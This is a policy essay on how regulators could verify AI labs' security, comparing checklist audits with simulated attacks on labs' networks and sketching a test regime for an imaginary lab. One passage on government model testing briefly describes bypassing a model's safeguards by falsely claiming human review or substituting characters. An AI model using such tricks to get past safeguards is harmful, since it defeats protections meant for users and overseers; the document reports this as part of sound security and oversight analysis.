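Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) contains the most direct US proposal for testing AI developers' security through simulated attacks. Developers would have to run regular red-teaming and penetration tests covering model weights, algorithmic secrets, training infrastructure and insider threats. Each developer would then report to a government agency the categories of problems found and its progress in fixing them. Anthropic also wants the government to try running such tests itself, or jointly with developers, as the field matures.

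The proposal covers more than weights, and it would make labs test their defenses against dishonest employees as well as outsiders. But each lab would arrange its own tests, at least at first, and could choose an undemanding tester or a narrow scope. "Categories of findings" may also leave out the most important results. A lab could report two problems with access control, both fixed, without mentioning that the testers had copied the weights undetected.

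Four months later, a leak revealed a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the labs' models. A lab could pay its evaluator as long as payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

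The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers, but Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The six scanning services that certified a flawed online shop partly support that worry. Four of them were on the card industry's approved list, so a licence is not enough on its own.

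Anthropic had described the same danger in its June framework, calling it "evaluator shopping." It suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. It also proposed exploring a licensing system.

The June framework doesn't show that the draft bill would require the penetration tests. In a statement printed in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft turned the framework's ideas into legislative language but left out some of what the company would like to see in law. Hashim praised the draft's provisions on company security but did not describe them. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft, but the change it described concerns which state laws the bill would override.

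OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would require large developers to hire an outside auditor each year. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, pointed out that the audit would test whether a lab complied with its own framework, not whether its public reports were complete or its redactions justified. She also noted that the certified assessors the blueprint relies on don't exist yet. The FRONTIER Act would have the same problem with its verifiers, and the bill gives very large developers up to a year to hire one after the first suitable organisation gets a licence.

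The table compares the rules and the most relevant proposal. "Audit" means a check that the lab did what it promised, and "judgement" means an opinion on whether its protection is sufficient.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Document | Audit | Judgement | Test by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Yes | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Yes | No | No | No |
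| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, in use | Yes, mainly for the AI Office | Outside security review in some cases | By regulators | Yes, or an equivalent measure |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes | Yes, yearly | Yes, for the largest developers | Only if later rules or a verifier's plan include it |
| Anthropic's June framework | Proposal | Yes | The lab certifies its own compliance | Outside review of the lab's risk reports | Yes, arranged by the lab |

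### Testing a model is different from testing a lab

Governments already test AI models, and news reports sometimes call these tests security reviews. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give CAISI access to unreleased models, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. Developers sometimes provide versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can see what the model can do.

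These tests are useful, but they don't measure whether a lab can keep intruders from copying its model weights. In one of them, testers found they could get around an Anthropic model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed something, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic fixed the problem. The finding concerned how the model responds to users, not the security of Anthropic's network, and a model could pass every one of these tests even if its weights were stored on a server with a default password.

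The UK AI Security Institute's results with the simulated network Zero Energy are evidence of how well OpenAI's models can attack a network, but they don't show how well OpenAI defends its own.

### What the labs show voluntarily

Labs give their business customers some security evidence that no AI law requires. OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against published criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and an accredited body certifies that a company's management system meets it.

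Both involve an outsider examining evidence, which SB 53 does not require. But the company largely decides which services and systems the assessment covers. A customer who wants to know whether a chatbot provider protects uploaded files may get a good answer from a report that leaves out the computers where the lab trains its next model. The payment card standard's narrow scope left a similar gap.

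The labs' own safety frameworks address weights more directly. Google DeepMind has used RAND's levels in its framework to recommend how strongly to protect models with particular dangerous abilities. In May 2025, Anthropic activated a stricter security standard, meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers but not the most sophisticated states. One of its measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, this limit would force a thief to copy them slowly, giving defenders more time to notice.

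A lab can easily describe a measure like this in a framework, and an auditor could confirm the limit by trying to exceed it. It is harder to tell whether the defenders would notice a slow theft without running a simulated attack. In the SILENTSHIELD test, for example, the agency's monitoring tools missed a large burst of traffic.

Some labs do commission attacks on themselves. In *Security on the path to AGI* (March 2025), OpenAI announced that the security company SpecterOps was running simulated attacks across OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems, but gave no results. In 2025, Anthropic's scaling policy also called for periodic, broad tests by independent expert red teams.

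Labs have good reasons not to publish a full account of how a red team broke in. But once they have fixed the weaknesses, they could publish the attack's starting point, whether the testers reached the model weights, and how long the defenders took to notice. Without at least that much, an outsider can't tell a lab that caught its red team in 20 minutes from one that never noticed it.

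## Should a regulator audit AI labs against a checklist or test them by attack?

A regulator should both audit AI labs against a checklist and test them by attack. A short list of required controls gives labs clear duties, and the controls keep out weaker attackers. A realistic attack shows whether the controls work together and whether anyone notices an intruder. Financial regulators in the UK and the EU already require large banks to undergo such tests, although the public learns little about how any one bank did.

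### The case for a checklist

Suppose a regulator requires multifactor authentication on every account that can reach a lab's model weights. The lab can tell in advance whether it complies, an inspector can check by trying to log in, and a court can enforce the rule. The regulator can also compare labs by asking each one the same question. A red team's break-in is harder to judge because skilled red teams often get into well-run networks, so a lab could argue that any of its rivals would have failed the same test.

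It also matters whether security standards are legally binding. Mitch and colleagues describe in their RAND report how the US electricity industry ran its own voluntary standards for reliability and security for years. Some companies didn't fully follow them, and the industry's standards body asked for the power to penalise those companies, which Congress granted in 2005. Voluntary standards could have the same problem among AI labs, because a lab that slows down to improve its security may fall behind one that doesn't. The RAND researchers think companies are more willing to pay for security if they trust that their rivals must meet the same requirements.

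Checklists are also cheap enough to apply widely. The US health privacy law covers more than a million organisations, and no government could send a red team to each. This argument is weaker for frontier AI, which only a few companies develop.

The military's test results support the claim that basic controls keep out weaker attackers. In 2022, a multifactor authentication prompt kept CISA's red team out of one operator's sensitive system.

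But someone independent has to verify compliance with the checklist. The Pentagon at first let its contractors attest to their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. When auditors examined a sample of contractors in 2019, they found missing multifactor authentication, poor handling of known vulnerabilities and badly protected government information. Mitch and colleagues report that many contractors now need an outside assessment to win a contract. Health officials also relied mainly on self-assessment in the early years of the privacy law, then began auditing a sample and found widespread noncompliance.

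### The case for testing by attack

The public mostly needs to know whether someone could steal a lab's models or tamper with them, and a simulated attack is the most direct way to find out. It also tests for weaknesses that auditors find hard to examine, such as attack routes that cross several systems and alerts that nobody reads, both of which helped the SILENTSHIELD team.

Paperwork is less likely to satisfy a red team than an auditor. A lab can rewrite its incident plan in the week before an audit, but a better plan won't help it pass a red-team test if the testers have already copied its files.

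A security goal also goes out of date more slowly than a list of settings. Mitch and colleagues distinguish prescriptive standards, which specify how to protect something, from outcome-based standards, which specify the result and leave the method open. In their example, a rule requiring a fence may suit a factory, but for a university building that stores dangerous chemicals on an open campus, it makes more sense to control who can enter. A regime built on goals still has to be kept up to date. The Department of Homeland Security gave chemical plants 18 security goals but went more than a decade without reviewing its cybersecurity guidance for the program, and some plants found that the standards were no longer relevant to them.

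A regulator can also set an outcome-based rule without testing the outcome. Each high-risk chemical plant wrote a plan for meeting Homeland Security's goals, and officials had to decide whether the plan was good enough. The RAND researchers acknowledge that such decisions are subjective. A rule telling AI labs to "prevent criminal groups from copying the weights" could likewise leave officials judging how convincing a lab's plan sounds. They would learn more about the lab's security by having someone try to copy the weights.

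### Why combine them?

An audit shows whether a lab has done what the regulator expects of every lab, while an attack shows whether a particular kind of intruder could reach a particular target at the time. A regulator needs both, and each makes the other more useful. An inspector could find a default password before the attack, and it would be wasteful to pay experts for three months of work if they get in with one on the first day. After an attack, auditors can look for the same weakness elsewhere in the network. The Social Security Administration needed this follow-up because it could fix a problem in one location and then find it in another.

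Combining audits and attack tests has drawbacks. The same security staff have to prepare for the audits and deal with the testers' findings. A lab can also quote whichever result is more flattering, much as the Social Security Administration answered questions about a takeover by citing the government's cybersecurity goals.

The regulator should therefore decide in advance what happens when an audit and an attack test give different results. A successful attack should outweigh a good audit, because it proves that a route existed. A missing control should still count against the lab if the attack fails, because the testers may have lacked the time or skill to exploit it.

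### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues based their proposals on 17 interviews and a comparison of US security regimes. They count seven regimes, though their table lists eight: chemical plants, electricity, nuclear power, classified work, defence contractors' networks, cloud services, health records and payment cards. They found no single best model, but they did find that compliance suffered when a regime lacked clear requirements, independent checks, penalties or a capable regulator. For example, the number of investigators enforcing the health privacy law fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose substantially.

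The researchers then set out four ways to improve security at AI labs. The last two columns give their own estimates.

| Option | Who takes part | Main outside checks | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | Audits, inspections and government penetration tests | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want federal customers | Outside audits and vulnerability scans | Medium | Medium |
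| Industry certification | Developers that volunteer | Outside audits and vulnerability scans | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Developers that volunteer | Access to government penetration tests | Low | Low |

The first option combines a checklist with attack tests, and it is the only one that would require independent government penetration tests. Red teams from the National Security Agency or CISA would attack the developers of the most powerful models and report the results to the regulator. These developers would have to meet a baseline of prescriptive controls as well as outcome-based standards, such as keeping sophisticated state attackers away from the weights.

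The estimates in the table are reasonable, but they are judgements, since the researchers had too little data to compare the regimes' results.

The fourth option is the easiest to start because it needs no new law. The researchers suggest beginning with "purple team" exercises, in which government testers work openly with a lab's defenders. These exercises would build trust and could find serious flaws, but they can't show whether the defenders would notice an attack without warning.

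### What is different about AI labs?

The small number of labs makes frequent attack tests practical, but it also makes the results hard to report anonymously. A regulator can report that "one bank failed to detect the testers" without identifying the bank, but if it oversees only five labs, readers will guess which one failed.

An agency like Social Security has many databases to protect, while a thief who copies one set of weights from an AI lab has the whole model, the lab's most valuable asset. A red team testing a lab therefore has a clear goal, to copy the weights. Detecting a theft afterwards does little good, so the test should measure whether defenders notice in time to stop the copying.

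AI labs may face more capable attackers than those most civilian agencies have faced in published tests. Mitch and colleagues favour government red teams partly because some can use classified intelligence to imitate particular states. But the Pentagon's testers have struggled to imitate the most advanced attackers, so a lab could pass such a test and still lose its model weights to a foreign intelligence service.

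Labs also change quickly. They buy new computers, hire staff and train new models, so a lab's network may have changed a great deal since it was tested. For the same reason, a detailed list of controls could go out of date faster than it would at an agency.

The largest difference between federal agencies and AI labs may be who learns the results. An inspector general told Congress about the takeovers at Social Security, and the agency's managers could not keep them private. AI labs have no inspector general, and a lab that hires a red team owns the report and can keep it private. Labs may also resist government testers to protect trade secrets and customers' data, or because they fear that each discovered weakness will bring more scrutiny. A regulator that wants the results therefore needs a legal right to them.

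### Regulators that already require attacks

British regulators have used a program called CBEST since 2014 to test important financial firms by attack. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has a similar requirement, called threat-led penetration testing. Copla's *DORA Threat-Led Penetration Testing (TLPT) Requirements* explains that firms must be tested at least every three years. The table draws mainly on the Bank of England's guide for firms, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets the detailed EU rules.

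| | CBEST | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Firms tested | Those the regulators select, plus some that ask | Systemically important banks and other major financial firms, unless the authority exempts them |
| Frequency | At the regulators' request, including after incidents | At least every three years |
| Choice of testers | The firm hires from an accredited list | The firm chooses, but the authority can block its choice |
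| Usual length of the attack | About 14 weeks | At least 12 weeks |
| Who sees the findings | The firm and its regulators, who don't get technical details | The firm and the authority, which can ask for sensitive details to be left out |
| Follow-up | Regulators track the firm's repairs | The firm submits a repair plan with root causes |

In both programs, testers attack the systems that the firm uses every day, and only a small control group at the firm knows about the test. If the testers get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg-up", such as an account inside the network, so that they can test the next stage. The report then has to make clear which steps the testers achieved without help. Social Security and the Census Bureau argued with their testers about this kind of help, but in these programs it's part of the agreed method.

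The firm chooses and pays its testers, which gives them a reason to be gentle. The Bank of England tries to counter this by accrediting testers and telling them to report any firm that manipulates a test, for example by leaving out vulnerable systems or warning its security staff. Since 2025 it has strongly encouraged firms to change testers between assessments, and regulators will ask any firm that doesn't to explain why.

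A weakness of the EU rules is that a firm permitted to use its own staff as testers has to hire outsiders only for every third test. If it is tested once every three years, it could go nine years between tests by outsiders.

The Bank of England says CBEST is "not a pass/fail test". Under DORA, a firm receives an attestation if its test met the rules, even if the testers reached every target. This approach is sensible because firms have less reason to arrange easy tests if a break-in doesn't count as a violation.

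The public gets only a summary of CBEST results. Before 2023, regulators shared results only with participating firms, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments, in which testers exploited unpatched systems, weak passwords, poorly tuned alerts, and helpdesks that did little to check callers' identities. Staff at some firms kept passwords in spreadsheets or open file shares, much like the former employee whose password list helped the SILENTSHIELD team.

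Across the 13 assessments, the regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per firm. One tactic might be as minor as collecting employees' names, so the total doesn't measure how many systems were taken over. The summary doesn't give the number of firms that lost control of an important system or how long their defenders took to notice. The firms also rated their own handling of threat intelligence, and on average they beat their targets in every area. A firm can study attackers carefully and still leave a server unpatched, so these ratings don't contradict the break-ins, but they are another reason not to rely on self-assessment.

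CBEST shows that regulators can sustain a program of attacks on the live systems of important companies for more than a decade. The regulators haven't published results that can be compared from year to year, so we can't tell from CBEST whether the companies became harder to break into. The EU's detailed rules for such tests follow an older framework, TIBER-EU, but they took effect only in July 2025 and don't have much of a record yet.

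### Can software keep a checklist up to date?

The US government is trying to improve its checklist for cloud services by automating it. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has approved cloud services for federal agencies since 2011. In early 2025 it began an overhaul called 20x, and its new rules came out in June 2026. Under the older system, Rev5, companies wrote long descriptions of their controls, and assessors checked them at a single point in time. GRC Report's *Proof Over Paperwork* describes how 20x replaces much of this with machine-readable evidence and continuous checks of live systems.

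FedRAMP's move from Rev5 to 20x is far from complete. The main 20x application routes opened on August 31, 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027, and existing ones will stay active until at least the end of 2028. It plans to update its rules every year, which should make stale standards less of a problem.

Automation could have caught several of the failures in the federal record. A script can test every firewall each night and search the whole network for administrator passwords that nobody has changed in eight years, which an auditor who samples ten systems can't do. But a script that relied on the SILENTSHIELD agency's incomplete list of managed accounts would have missed the two accounts that mattered.

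The new rules are still largely about controls. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) links each indicator to entries in NIST's control catalogue. One indicator calls for companies to keep reviewing how well their documented procedures for changing systems work. A company could do this faithfully while its staff ignored an alarm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) notes that some incidents must now be reported within as little as 15 minutes, but companies can only report intrusions they have noticed.

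FedRAMP also leaves out much of what an AI regulator would care about. Federal agencies can use some leading models through approved cloud services. Mitch and colleagues point out that this lets a developer serve the government without applying the full set of controls to the systems where it builds its models.

### A design for an imaginary lab

Suppose a lab called Larkfield has 2,000 employees and keeps its model weights on computers separate from its office network. Its regulator wants it to meet Level 3 on RAND's scale, which means stopping criminal groups and dishonest insiders.

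If the FRONTIER Act passes and Larkfield is large enough to need a licensed verifier, the regulator could require the design below through the Act's minimum requirements for assessments. The U.S. House bill would also require verifiers to explain how they would order repairs and check them, and verifiers would lose their licences if new technology made their methods obsolete.

The regulator starts with about 30 controls that an inspector can check by hand. They include multifactor authentication on every account that can reach the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that store them. The inspector takes the list of administrator accounts from the network itself, so that it includes accounts outside the official management system. Larkfield has to fix any control it misses, whereas the federal formula averages the results, so an agency can make up for an unprotected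 administrator account by managing its suppliers better.

The strongest objection to this list is that staff will work towards it and neglect other risks. New York City's cyber command spent about four months preparing for one audit. A shorter list takes less time to prepare for but is more likely to omit something important. The attack test can reveal these omissions. If the testers get in through a weakness that isn't on the list, the regulator can add it at the next yearly review.

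### The attack on Larkfield

Once a year, a red team attacks Larkfield, and only five of its employees know about it. The regulator picks the team from an approved list, and Larkfield pays. This is stricter than the rules for banks, but it means Larkfield can't pick a lenient tester. Online shops can, because they choose their own scanning services.

Before the attack, the regulator and the control group write down its terms:

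- The team imitates a criminal group of ten people with several months and up to $1 million.
- It starts from the public internet and later gets an ordinary employee's laptop.
- It tries to copy a dummy file as large as the real weights and to gain the access it would need to alter a training run.

Agreeing on the starting access prevents the kind of argument that followed the tests at Social Security and the Census Bureau.

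Attacking live systems is dangerous. The European Commission warns of crashes, lost data and interrupted services, and a mistake at Larkfield could ruin an expensive training run. The control group can therefore pause the test at any time, and the team only has to show that it could alter the training run, not actually alter it. Larkfield can also exclude a system that is too fragile, as Social Security did with its mainframes, but the public summary has to disclose the exclusion so that the lab can't secretly exclude its weakest system.

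Secrecy is harder to preserve, because a test team that controls the network might be able to reach the real weights as well as the dummy file, and a dishonest tester could steal them. Background checks and close supervision reduce this risk but can't remove it. The regulator has to weigh it against the risk of leaving open attack routes that nobody has looked for.

The supply of testers is also limited. Suppose the rules cover six labs, and each needs a four-month test and a two-month retest every year. That is 36 months of work, or three teams working full time. The EU's minimum team has three people, so nine testers could do it. If each team had ten people, like the criminal group it imitates, the regulator would need 30.

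Finding thirty skilled people is hard but possible. RAND's next security level assumes 100 attackers working for a year, which no regulator could replicate for every lab. Giving testers some information or access at the start can partly make up for a smaller team, and AI models could cheaply repeat known attacks between the yearly tests. Even so, a claim that a lab can stop leading state attackers would rest more on judgement than on a test.

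### Grades, repairs and a retest

The regulator records how far the team got and how quickly Larkfield responded. Here are invented results for the first test and for a retest by a different team.

| | First test | Retest after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| From the internet | Team failed to get in | Not repeated |
| From a laptop: control of the office network | Day 9 | Day 26 |
| From a laptop: dummy weights | Copied by day 31 | Not copied |
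| Defenders first noticed | Day 40 | Day 27 |
| Result against the Level 3 attacker | Goal reached | Goal not reached in 8 weeks |

A pass-or-fail grade based on whether the testers took over the office network would be "fail" both times, which would hide most of the improvement. The federal maturity ratings have a similar flaw, since two agencies with very different scores can both be rated "not effective".

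Grades look more precise than they are. The second team may have been less skilled, and its eight-week test was shorter than the first. The regulator can reduce this problem by sending each team to several labs and publishing the length of every test, but it shouldn't rank two labs based on a difference of a few days.

After the first test, Larkfield gets 30 days to fix critical weaknesses and 90 days for moderate ones, the example deadlines Mitch and colleagues suggest. It must also find the root cause of each weakness and look for the same problem elsewhere. Larkfield is then retested because organisations often leave known flaws open, as the military's repeat tests showed.

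Thirty days may be too short to rebuild something like a login system, and a rushed repair can create new weaknesses. The regulator can extend the deadline if Larkfield adds a temporary safeguard and a named executive accepts the remaining risk in writing. Larkfield still can't move a more capable model onto the affected computers until the repair is finished. The Pentagon, by contrast, expanded MHS GENESIS while old flaws were still unfixed.

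The regulator fines Larkfield for missing a required control, misleading the testers or ignoring a repair deadline, but not for the break-in itself. Repeated failures still bring repairs, restrictions and bad publicity, which answers the objection that a lab could fail every year without punishment.

### What the public learns

The regulator reads the full technical report at Larkfield's offices so that it doesn't have to store a second record of the lab's weaknesses. It needs the full report because a briefing can leave out an important finding, as Social Security's inspector general learned after the 2015 test.

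The public gets a one-page summary once Larkfield has finished the critical repairs, or after six months if it hasn't. The summary gives the date of the test, the kind of attacker, the starting access, any excluded systems, the goals reached and how long the defenders took to notice. If SILENTSHIELD or the CBEST tests had come with such summaries for named organisations, outsiders could have compared the results with official ratings.

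Publishing test results lets customers and lawmakers see whether a lab's security is improving, but it may also help attackers choose the weakest lab. With only a few labs, the regulator can't hide which one did badly, and with a six-month limit, some weaknesses might still be unfixed. The regulator can reduce the risk by leaving out how the testers got in, but it can't remove it entirely.

A good result may cause more trouble than a bad one, because Larkfield will want to advertise it. The summary should therefore state that a team imitating a criminal group, starting from an employee's laptop, failed to copy the dummy weights in eight weeks, and that the result expires after a year. It should not describe the lab as "secure to Level 3". Some readers will still take the result as proof that nobody can steal the weights, but the regulator can at least forbid Larkfield to quote it without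 the conditions and the expiry date.
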